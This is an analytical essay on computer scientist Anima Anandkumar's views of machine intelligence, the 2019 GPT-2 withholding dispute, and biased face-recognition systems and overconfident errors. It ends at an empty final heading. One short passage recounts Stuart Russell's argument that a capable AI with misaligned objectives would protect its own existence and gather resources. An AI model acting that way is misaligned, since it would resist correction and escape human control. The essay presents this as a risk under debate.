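# Anima Anandkumar on AI hype, existential risk and near-term harms

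## Anandkumar's work and her definition of machine intelligence

Anima Anandkumar is an Indian-born computer scientist and the Bren Professor of Computing and Mathematical Sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). She builds AI models of physical processes such as weather and fluid flow. For about seven years, she held research posts at Amazon and then Nvidia alongside her university work. She also comments publicly on what deserves to be called intelligent, how companies oversell their AI systems, whom faulty systems hurt, and what AI can do for science.

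Those comments are part of a wider argument about which dangers of AI deserve attention. Some researchers worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others worry more about near-term harm, the damage that deployed AI systems already do or could soon do, such as making biased decisions. People on both sides accuse each other of hype, meaning claims about AI systems, whether hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence. Since late 2022, much of the argument has been about language models, AI systems like the one behind ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

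### Posts, dates and business interests

According to her curriculum vitae, Anandkumar was a principal scientist at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, from 2016 to 2018, and has been a Caltech professor since 2017. It also lists her as director of AI research at Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the AI industry uses, from 2018 to 2022, and as senior director there from 2022 to 2023. Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) reports that she and her husband, the engineer Benedikt Jenik, started the company Accelerated Understanding in early 2024. It stayed out of public view until its launch on 25 August 2026.

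Its product is built on neural operators, the technology for which Anandkumar is best known. An ordinary neural network takes in a fixed grid of numbers and puts out another. If it is trained on temperature maps of California with 128 squares on each side, it generally becomes less accurate when used to produce a map with 256, because it has learned only from the coarser grid. A neural operator learns the underlying function, the temperature at every point, so a user can produce the map at whatever resolution is needed. Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* uses the California map to explain a test in which neural operators trained at one resolution stayed accurate at a coarser and a finer one. In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026), an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Anandkumar compares an ordinary network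 to a photograph made of pixels, which blurs when you zoom in, and a neural operator to a vector drawing, which stays sharp.

The company wants to sell one such model to many industries, including chip design, robotics, weather and energy. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) reports the company's claim that its model handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt in tests. According to the same story, Project Prometheus, an AI venture backed by Jeff Bezos, offered to make Anandkumar its public face and give the couple a 35 per cent stake, but they turned it down. She declined to discuss who funds her own company, though she said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had encouraged her to pursue the idea.

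Up to 2023 Anandkumar worked for companies that gain from enthusiasm about AI, so her warnings against hype went, if anything, against her employers' interest. Since early 2024 she has had a product to sell that competes with language models for some industrial work, and any criticism of language models also helps promote it. The criticism may still be right, but her later statements need more outside support than her earlier ones.

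### Four cases and an argument

In February 2022, while still a director at Nvidia, Anandkumar gave a long podcast interview to the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York. She defined intelligence as "the ability to learn from experiences and adapt", and insisted that an intelligent system must both learn from its experiences and then change its behaviour.

Many psychologists have said something similar. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) collected dozens of older definitions, including W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Their earlier, shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, described learning and adapting from experience as perhaps the most common way of thinking about intelligence. Anandkumar's version is distinctive in what she includes and excludes.

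Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is out. Her reason is that it worked by brute force, searching through moves on a scale no human could, where a human player relies on intuition. (Her phrase was "searching through everything", which is loose. No machine can search all of chess, and Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached.)

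Anandkumar's definition also excludes Boston Dynamics' acrobatic robots, whose back flips many people take for intelligence. She says very clever engineers coded the moves by hand in advance, and the robots only carry them out. This may be too stark, since a robot has to correct its balance as it moves to land a flip. If so, the robots adapt a little, and her distinction is one of degree.

The kitchen robot is her example of the opposite mistake. Nvidia's robotics group in Seattle had built a kitchen where robots would learn to cook. Making an omelette doesn't impress people, but it requires the robot to recognise the utensils, know which one to grasp and when, and break the goal into smaller tasks. The robot should also get better at learning, just as someone who has cooked many dishes picks up a new cuisine faster than a beginner. She said in 2022 that all this was still extremely hard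 for AI agents.

Anandkumar sees learning and adapting in almost every living thing. She said people were watching it happen with the coronavirus too, "so there is intelligence there".

She drew a general lesson from the machines, which comes out like this in premises:

1. People judge a machine by what would impress them in a fellow human. Few humans are brilliant at chess, so brilliant chess looks like a sign of a brilliant mind.
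2. A computer has far more memory and speed than a human, and with good programming these can be enough to produce the same performance without any learning or adapting.
3. Intelligence is learning and adapting.
4. So an impressive result from a computer is not by itself evidence of intelligence.

She summed it up by saying, "It's not a level playing field." Others have stated the second premise independently. Legg and Hutter point out that memory and arithmetic tasks, which once seemed hallmarks of human intelligence and still appear in some intelligence tests, are trivial for a machine. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that the media mislead the public when they keep rating AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams.

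The conclusion is a little stronger than the premises allow. An impressive result can be some evidence of intelligence, though far from proof, and how much depends on whether anyone knows a shortcut that gets the same result without learning. There was one for chess, but nobody had found one for cooking in a stranger's kitchen, so a robot that managed it would be much better evidence of intelligence than Deep Blue was. Anandkumar's kitchen example seems to rely on this reasoning.

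Anandkumar is also somewhat inconsistent about Deep Blue. She faults it for not playing as humans do, although she warns against judging machines by human standards. Under her own definition, a better criticism is that Deep Blue could not adapt. Legg and Hutter observe that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. This criticism doesn't depend on whether the machine "thinks" like a person. A program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself would fare better under her definition, even if it searched through just as many moves.

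### A virus that learns

Most people will balk at the idea that a virus learns from experience. A single virus particle learns nothing. It copies itself with errors, some copies spread better than others, and after many generations the population has changed. Calling this learning from experience stretches both "learning" and "experience" so far that they may no longer describe anything that interests us.

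A surprising member of the class is not enough reason to reject Anandkumar's definition. Chen borrows four tests for a definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: it should stay close to the ordinary use of the word, be exact, be fruitful for science, and be simple. The first test rules out defining intelligence as the time you need to run 100 metres, but Carnap allowed big departures from ordinary use where science gains by them. Zoologists, for example, were right to stop counting whales as fish, even though this went against ordinary usage. Anandkumar could say that having one idea that covers animals, machines and evolving populations is worth accepting an odd case.

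Exactness is a harder test for her definition to meet. Chen objects that the words "learn well" in a dictionary definition can mean different things for a human and an AI system. The phrase "learn from experiences and adapt" has the same problem. A dog learns within one life, a virus across generations, and a neural network mostly during training, when an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers. The network's learning typically stops before the public uses the system. The psychologists could leave this vague because they were defining intelligence for people. Colvin's definition, another on Legg and Hutter's list, begins "A person possesses intelligence". The vagueness matters in Anandkumar's definition because she applies it to everything.

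Adding speed to Anandkumar's definition would fix much of the problem. Legg and Hutter argue that solving a hard problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions will eventually produce one that works. Intelligence then means learning quickly, given what the problem allows. A virus adapts almost exactly by trying a vast number of solutions, so under the amended definition it would still adapt but would score very low, about where most readers would place it. Anandkumar's remark that a practised cook learns a new cuisine faster suggests she might accept this amendment, though she did not propose it herself.

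### Goals and danger

Another objection is that, even if we accept her definition, whether a system deserves to be called intelligent may not matter when the worry is what AI might do to people, just as it made no difference to Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue.

The rival definition that Legg and Hutter propose fits this worry better: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts and receives signals back, and a reward signal stands for the goal. They turn the sentence into a formula:

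Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program describing it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the formula, so simple environments count more, and an agent gains little from a narrow talent in a complicated one. No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula can only be approximated.

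Deep Blue also scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a small weight, and the machine earns next to nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually picks the best. The two definitions agree about Deep Blue but differ on whether it matters how a system gets its results. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings. Learning will usually help an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, but their measure gives no credit for learning itself. A machine that reached its goals almost everywhere by memory and speed alone would count as highly intelligent under their definition, while on Anandkumar's argument it might not count as intelligent at all.

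The goal-based view works better for questions of danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about advanced AI, says that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", and that consciousness has nothing to do with it. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* sets out his reasoning. A decision is high-quality if it serves the machine's objective, whatever that is. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to define, and a capable enough machine will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources to pursue it.

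The word "intelligent" can confuse this discussion, as it did when Russell debated the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether the quest for true AI is an existential risk. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, much of the exchange was about what the word means. Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions. She may be right, but a powerful machine that was not intelligent in this sense could still do the damage.

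None of this refutes Anandkumar, because in 2022 she was telling the public what to be impressed by. She did not argue that unintelligent machines are safe, and in the same interview she worried about biased decisions automated at planetary scale, which a system can make without intelligence. The adaptability in her definition also matters for danger. Engineers can study a fixed program once and guard against it, but something that adapts may get around safeguards, as new variants of the coronavirus did.

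### Language models under her definition

The language models of 2026 are hard to judge by Anandkumar's 2022 definition. Developers typically fix a model's internal numbers before release, so in one sense it has stopped learning by the time anyone uses it. But it adapts within a task. When asked to repair a program, it can run the code, read the error message and try a different fix. It can also break a goal into smaller tasks, at least in work done on a computer, which is part of what Anandkumar had said was so hard for agents.

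Her own publications include systems that go further, because the software around the model stores experience so that it remains after the task ends. Her curriculum vitae lists Voyager, in which a language model plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and keeps the ones that work for later use, and LeanAgent, a theorem-proving system whose subtitle includes the phrase "lifelong learning".

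The view that only a lasting change inside the model counts as learning is defensible but hard to reconcile with the virus example. If a population of viruses learns because selection has reshaped it, then a network that training has reshaped has learned too, and an agent that changes course after a mistake is doing something closer to ordinary learning than either. Taken as broadly as Anandkumar took it, the 2022 definition makes the language-model agents of 2026 intelligent to some degree, though this is an inference from her words and she did not say it in the interview.

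Her warning about memory and speed still applies to language models. A model has taken in far more text than anyone could read, so when it passes an exam it may be recalling more than reasoning. Changing the rules, which exposed Deep Blue, can test for this. Mathematics contests partly do so, since they set new problems every year, and in the *Dædalus* essay Anandkumar grants that language models have reached gold-medal level in major ones.

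By 2026 her complaint about these models had changed. "The language-centric view of intelligence is humans at the centre," she told Reuters at the company's launch (in a story carried by AsiaOne), contrasting it with a "nature-centric" view that starts from physics. Two months later she told Business Standard that models built only on language lack physical grounding and cannot simulate how an experiment will turn out. The first remark continues her 2022 theme that people overrate whatever impresses them in other people, of which fluent speech is a likely example. The second adds a requirement, because under her earlier definition a system had to learn and adapt, but it could learn about anything. Her own technology would not obviously meet that earlier definition any better than language models do. She writes that neural operators can adapt to new information, but one that forecasts the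 weather after training, with its parameters fixed, is no more of a learner than a language model in the same state.

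## Hype, fear and openness in the 2019 dispute over GPT-2

Anandkumar clashed publicly with OpenAI over hype three years before the podcast interview. On 14 February 2019 the lab, then a nonprofit, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages. It could continue an opening line for several paragraphs. The best-known sample was a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

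OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model and its training data and code. Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, described this as the first known case of a major research group citing safety to keep AI work secret.

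OpenAI defended the decision tentatively, calling it an experiment and writing, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss when risky work should stay unpublished, a question people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long discussed. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, defended the decision on a live panel, which the podcast TWIML released as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). According to VentureBeat, they said they weren't highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm.

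Headline writers left out the doubts. In a report for The Verge, Vincent (2019) cites one headline that described an AI "so powerful it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity".

### Anandkumar's objections

Anandkumar, a critic of the decision, was on the same panel. She was at Nvidia by then, but stressed to Vincent that she spoke only for herself. He quotes a tweet in which she called the decision "Malicious BS", and a blog post in which she accused OpenAI of using its clout to make research "more closed and inaccessible". She was milder in her interview with him. She said she deeply admired the people at OpenAI and found the work interesting, but didn't think it warranted so much media attention, which she considered unhealthy for researchers and the public.

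The Next Web paraphrased Anandkumar as saying that she worries about fake news about AI, not about AI-generated fake news. That doesn't match what she told Vincent, which was that automated spam and misinformation were a real threat and that limiting access to this one model would not solve the problem.

The reason she gave him was that most academics could not afford the computing power to rebuild GPT-2, but determined or well-funded groups, including governments running propaganda campaigns, could get it fairly easily. On the panel, VentureBeat reports, she added that OpenAI's approach hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources, while imitators could already get most of what they needed from the published paper and blog post. Other critics complained that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results, look for faults in the model or work on countermeasures.

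### Fear as publicity

Anandkumar also accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait, according to an essay by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, carried by Zeus News. OpenAI's handling of the launch gave her complaint some support. It briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, so their stories came out on the same day. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that reporters had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Lipton thought the episode fitted OpenAI's habit of winning outsized attention for immature work by playing up safety, though he found it plausible that the staff were sincerely worried.

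Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, pointed to a financial motive, since publicity probably brings a nonprofit more donations. He had interned at OpenAI, knew some of the people involved, and believed they were sincere. He thought the questions they raised deserved serious attention even if they were acting out of greed.

OpenAI's announcement was much more sober than the coverage. OpenAI didn't use the phrase "too dangerous" in it, and admitted that the model repeated itself, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and produced reasonable samples only about half the time even on familiar topics. In her 2022 interview with the Carnegie Council, Anandkumar said that "the incentive is to hype up" and that companies should start by disclosing how their systems fail. OpenAI had done fairly well by that standard in 2019.

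OpenAI did much worse at showing that GPT-2 was dangerous. Delip Rao, an expert in text generation, told Vincent that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving it. The digital-rights group EFF objected that it had hinted at dangers without a detailed analysis to support them. Brundage conceded part of this, saying that OpenAI had wanted to warn about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2 and should have distinguished between them more precisely.

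Fear works as advertising because of that blurring. If a company announces a product and warns about its more powerful successors at the same time, readers will credit the product with the successors' powers, whether or not anyone intended this. Anandkumar's charge is sound as a description of this effect, but her accusation about motive is unproven, because a sincerely cautious laboratory with a press office might have behaved in much the same way.

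GPT-2 was also a bigger advance than some who mocked it suggested. Lipton called it good but ordinary work that any of tens of strong laboratories might have produced within a month or two. Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, answered with the results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict a word from a long stretch of earlier text. The test is scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the word, so lower is better. The previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score about 1 to 2. The gain came mostly from more data and computing power, but it was still large, and the exaggeration in February 2019 was much more about the model's danger than about how well it wrote.

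### The price of a copy

Anandkumar's claims about imitators and students seem to conflict. If GPT-2 was so easy to reproduce, students could have reproduced it too. A cost estimate by Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, removes most of the conflict. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reasoned as follows:

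1. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips one month to train.
2. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. If better algorithms made up for any extra passes through the data, training it in a month would take 80 chips.
3. Amazon rented out a server with eight such chips for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost around $50,000.
4. Trial and error might double the bill, to about $100,000.

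A group willing to wait ten months could make do with eight chips and a machine to hold them, which would cost around $20,000. A government can easily afford sums like these but most students can't, so Anandkumar could be right about both.

Her argument is weaker against people who want to do harm on a small budget. A state can already pay people to write propaganda, but Lowe feared that an automated writer would let lone trolls and small-time spammers run large campaigns without the money to hire thousands of people. Withholding the model would hinder them, at least for a while. Rao answered that a lack of good prose was rarely what stopped them. People who spread fake news mostly copy and paste from other stories, and spam filters check the sender's internet address and recent activity, for example, as well as the writing.

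Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. He thought release would bring misuse sooner, but secrecy would leave fewer people able to build defences. He did value the months it would take others to build a copy, and compared this delay to the computer security practice of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details.

### What the delay was worth

Two essays in the online magazine The Gradient took opposite sides on release. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as bombs and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons won't protect anyone from fallout, so society has to restrict access to them. Deception loses most of its power once people expect it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people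 knew that photographs could be altered, whereas anyone who has heard of Photoshop doubts a strange picture. Zhang wanted OpenAI to open source GPT-2 so that the public would learn to doubt text in the same way.

Zelikman thought the comparison failed because people communicate mainly through language and use pictures mostly to support what they say. Zelikman saw fake public support as the greater danger. When somebody flooded a US regulator with bogus comments against net neutrality, the comments were exposed by their near-identical wording, but GPT-2 could have worded each one differently. Readers could adapt by demanding proof of identity, trusting only people they already knew or insisting on longer posts, but each of these would make the internet worse in some way.

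The two essays disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zelikman agreed with Anandkumar that somebody would probably put a copy online within months, and that the actors with the most to gain could build their own. He still thought the delay was worthwhile, because it was practice on a fairly harmless case and gave lawmakers a chance to respond. Zhang would also have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

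OpenAI ended up somewhere between them. In May 2019 it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and watching for misuse after each step. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month and shared the larger ones with selected partners working on AI and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI published the next size in August and the full model in November.

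CSET reports that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, as Anandkumar had said others would. One of them, Connor Leahy, worked independently and announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but he kept it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. His work supports Anandkumar's view because it showed that a person outside the big laboratories could build a copy. However, OpenAI had been counting on persuasion, and it worked on Leahy, though it would probably not have worked on a propaganda agency.

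The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) reports that when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This gives Anandkumar's side only weak evidence that the alarm had been excessive. The public didn't have the full model for most of the nine months after GPT-2 was announced, so nobody can tell from that period what an immediate release would have done. Short machine-written comments are also hard to detect, as both Lowe and Zelikman had warned, so successful misuse might have gone unnoticed. And OpenAI's larger warning was about better models to come, which the lack of strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2 cannot refute.

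CSET found that people in AI policy had mostly welcomed OpenAI's experiment in norms while many machine-learning researchers resented it, and the field agreed on no firm rules that year. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence did stage the release of its own language model, Grover. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging GPT-2's release had done little, because the model was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

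Anandkumar's claim about students and poorer researchers is harder to assess. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, agreed with her that closed publication systematically favours large institutions, but argued that OpenAI had reduced the problem by sharing its work with trusted partners. But OpenAI chose those partners. Outsiders had to use the small model, and several of their analyses are listed in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the replication. This put them at a disadvantage, though in the case of GPT-2 it lasted less than a year.

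The barrier looked even weaker by 2024. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. That is about a five-thousandth of Howard's estimate. Willison also quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, who borrowed a lesson from financial trading that fairly describes the GPT-2 decision: you can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

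### Openness after GPT-2

Anandkumar's broadest worry in 2019 was that the field would turn away from openness, as OpenAI later did. When the company introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, its 98-page paper left out the model's size, training data and training method, as Schmidt (2023) complained in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*. That week OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023).

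The GPT-2 decision didn't necessarily cause OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, since OpenAI eventually published GPT-2. But OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing over time, so Anandkumar was right about the direction it was taking. The GPT-4 paper cited both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. When both favour withholding information, outsiders have no good way to tell how much safety influenced the decision, which makes her suspicion in 2019 more reasonable.

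In 2022 she had sounded optimistic, telling the Carnegie Council that AI research had "only grown to be even more open". She contrasted it with nuclear weapons research, which was too closed for most people to take part in, and said anybody could find good AI courses and plenty of code. Yet in the same interview she complained that big companies kept large models locked up, so that researchers could not study their biases and other harms, and she called for public computing power to let academics build such models openly. The two remarks are consistent if the first is about knowledge and the second about the largest models. GPT-4 was a setback for both kinds of openness, because OpenAI withheld the method as well as the model. Elsewhere, though, Willison notes that models much larger than GPT-2 were freely available by 2024.

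The nuclear comparison is a fair point about who gets to take part in a science, but it is a poor guide to safety, because governments had a good reason to close off nuclear weapons research. Zhang, who sided with Anandkumar on GPT-2, would restrict any destructive technology that was dangerous enough. Public familiarity is a plausible defence against the fluent lies GPT-2 could write, but it would not protect against a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. Anandkumar's argument about imitators would also be weaker for such a model if it cost a thousand times as much to train as GPT-2, since far fewer groups could afford to copy it.

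## Bias, overconfident errors and undisclosed failures as the harms she names

When a Carnegie Council interviewer asked Anandkumar in 2022 what seriously concerned her about AI, she said it needed safeguards. She admitted that this was a cop-out because every technology needs them, but she thought AI needed them more because it was automating "at planet scale" the biased decisions people had been making on a small scale. She said this was happening very quickly and that many of the changes might be irreversible. She also worried about the enormous amount of data being gathered about people's lives and how far AI could change their behaviour.

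She imagined a system that works for 99 per cent of the population and is terrible for the other 1 per cent. "Do we want such an AI?" she asked. She found the question hard, and said that society would have to make trade-offs but needed to see test results first.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose a system checks the identity of 10,000 people, with an error rate of 1 per cent for 9,900 of them and 40 per cent for the other 100. It makes 99 + 40 = 139 errors, or 1.39 per cent overall. A buyer who sees only the overall figure will think the system is excellent, although people in the small group are 40 times as likely to suffer an error.

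Many systems also report how confident they are in each answer. A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. If the system reports 95 per cent confidence on the small group and is right 60 per cent of the time, it is overconfident by 35 points. Overconfidence makes the errors more dangerous, because an operator who sees "95 per cent" has little reason to check. Averages hide this problem too. If the system is perfectly calibrated on the large group, its average confidence over all 10,000 people is 98.96 per cent and its accuracy is 98.61 per cent, a gap of about a third of a point.

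Anandkumar said that standard neural networks become overconfident because their learning objective encourages it. A network that sorts things into classes is usually trained to minimise a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.105 when p is 90 per cent and 0.010 when p is 99 per cent. So even after the network gets every training example right, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 100 per cent. That confidence then carries over to new cases, where the network is right less often.

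This slightly overstates the objective's role. The same formula heavily penalises confident mistakes (the loss is about 4.6 when p is 1 per cent), and a network with unlimited fresh data would minimise its loss by giving the true probabilities. Overconfidence comes largely from training repeatedly on a limited set of examples until the network fits them almost perfectly. People who rarely appear in those examples are at particular risk, because the network has had little chance to learn what they look like or how often it gets them wrong.

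Anandkumar thought it almost impossible to make a network correct in entirely new situations without giving it extra knowledge. She said it was easier to make the network report low confidence in those situations, and she and her colleagues had developed methods for doing so. Such reports would help the operator more than the person the system fails. If the system in the example reported 60 per cent confidence on the small group, it would be perfectly calibrated and still wrong about 40 of every 100 people in that group.

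### Uncertainty and consciousness

Anandkumar brought up overconfidence when asked whether AI could become conscious. She said consciousness has many definitions, and that a mathematically well-posed one is awareness of uncertainty, including "knowing what you don't know". She already saw some awareness of the surroundings in drones that judge whether it is safe to land, but said awareness of one's own limitations was harder. She called these two kinds of awareness together "the beginning, the underpinnings, of consciousness".

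This proposal is attractive because researchers can compare a machine's stated confidence with its results, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether the machine experiences anything.

A system can be well calibrated without being conscious. A printed table showing how often it has rained in a city on each date of the year will give well-calibrated forecasts as long as the climate stays the same, and nobody thinks the table is conscious. Engineers can often remove much of a network's overconfidence by dividing its raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, and that division is unlikely to make the network more conscious. Many people are also badly overconfident even though they are conscious.

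Anandkumar could reply that the table isn't aware of its uncertainty and merely contains numbers that match the weather. That is a fair distinction, but it makes her definition depend on awareness, which calibration doesn't measure. The proposal is much better as a safety requirement, since a system that reports low confidence on problems it can't handle reliably gives people a reason to intervene.

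### The face-recognition studies

Her examples of confident errors were software that misidentified famous Black women as men and software that classified members of Congress as criminals. Both examples are based on real tests, though she described them loosely.

The best-known study is by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, who tested three commercial systems that guess gender from a photograph. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

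| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the range of skin types was widest. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors in the South African set were on darker-skinned women.

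Only IBM's system gave confidence scores. They were near 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Anandkumar's account leaves out these lower scores, which were some sign that the system was less reliable for darker-skinned women. But the system was right only about 65 per cent of the time on those women, so if the scores are read as probabilities, they were still too high by roughly ten points or more.

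In PBS Frontline's August 2019 interview *Anima Anandkumar*, she credited *Gender Shades* with showing that software mistook Michelle Obama and Serena Williams for men. But the study tested software only on parliamentarians' faces. According to Campus Safety's *Is Amazon's Face-Detection Service Racially Biased?* (2019), the Obama error came to light in YouTube videos about Amazon's face software, Rekognition, which *Gender Shades* had not tested.

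The Congress example comes from an American Civil Liberties Union test described in Snow (2018), *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The group loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into Rekognition and compared them with every sitting member, using Amazon's default settings. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 per cent of Congress. People of colour held about 20 per cent of the seats but accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the false matches, so the software wrongly matched roughly one in ten of them, compared with one in 25 other members. Rekognition reported that two faces were similar; it didn't classify anyone as a criminal, which is how Anandkumar described it. A similarity score is not the probability that two faces belong to the same person, but an officer who treats a match as an identification can still do the same damage.

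### The letter to Amazon

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the parliamentary test in August 2018 and added Amazon. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing*, found that the three companies in the original study had all released new versions within seven months and had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for this group was 31.37 per cent. AWS, the Amazon division where Anandkumar had worked, objected that the researchers had not used its recommended face-recognition features and that it could not reproduce their results.

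On 3 April 2019, 26 researchers called on Amazon in a letter to stop selling Rekognition to police departments. The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019) names Anandkumar among them, and she told PBS Frontline that she had signed because of Amazon's response to the research. *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology* (Metz and Singer, 2019) quotes the letter's complaint that there were "no laws or required standards" to stop police use of Rekognition from infringing civil liberties.

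Amazon had argued that guessing gender and recognising a face are separate applications. Anandkumar answered that gender is the easier task, and that software must get the gender right before it can identify the person. This last claim is doubtful, because face-recognition software can compare two faces without first deciding on a gender. But her argument needed only a weaker premise, which she also gave, that both kinds of software learn from photographs that underrepresent the same people.

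Tests of face recognition itself have since supported her. NIST, the US standards institute, found in 2019 that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that such gaps occur even with good photographs because some algorithms produce higher similarity scores for some groups, possibly because the training data included too few of their faces. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps remained in September 2026.

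### A failure that British police knew about

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that UK police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory compared pictures of 401 volunteers with a database of about 180,000 images. When the person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

The results were much worse when the person was not in the database and the software should have returned nobody. With the similarity threshold at 0.8, it wrongly returned somebody in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 5.5 per cent for Black people and 9.9 per cent for Black women. A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 91.9 per cent of searches.

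The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reported that over 99 per cent of searches for people in the database succeeded, and said the bias appeared "in a limited set of circumstances". The tool, which police use about 25,000 times a month, is close to the system Anandkumar imagined.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the next month. The Home Office and the chiefs' council would not say which threshold was in use in late 2025. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only a week before its *Statement on the National Physical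 Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when she was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

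### Testing her remedies

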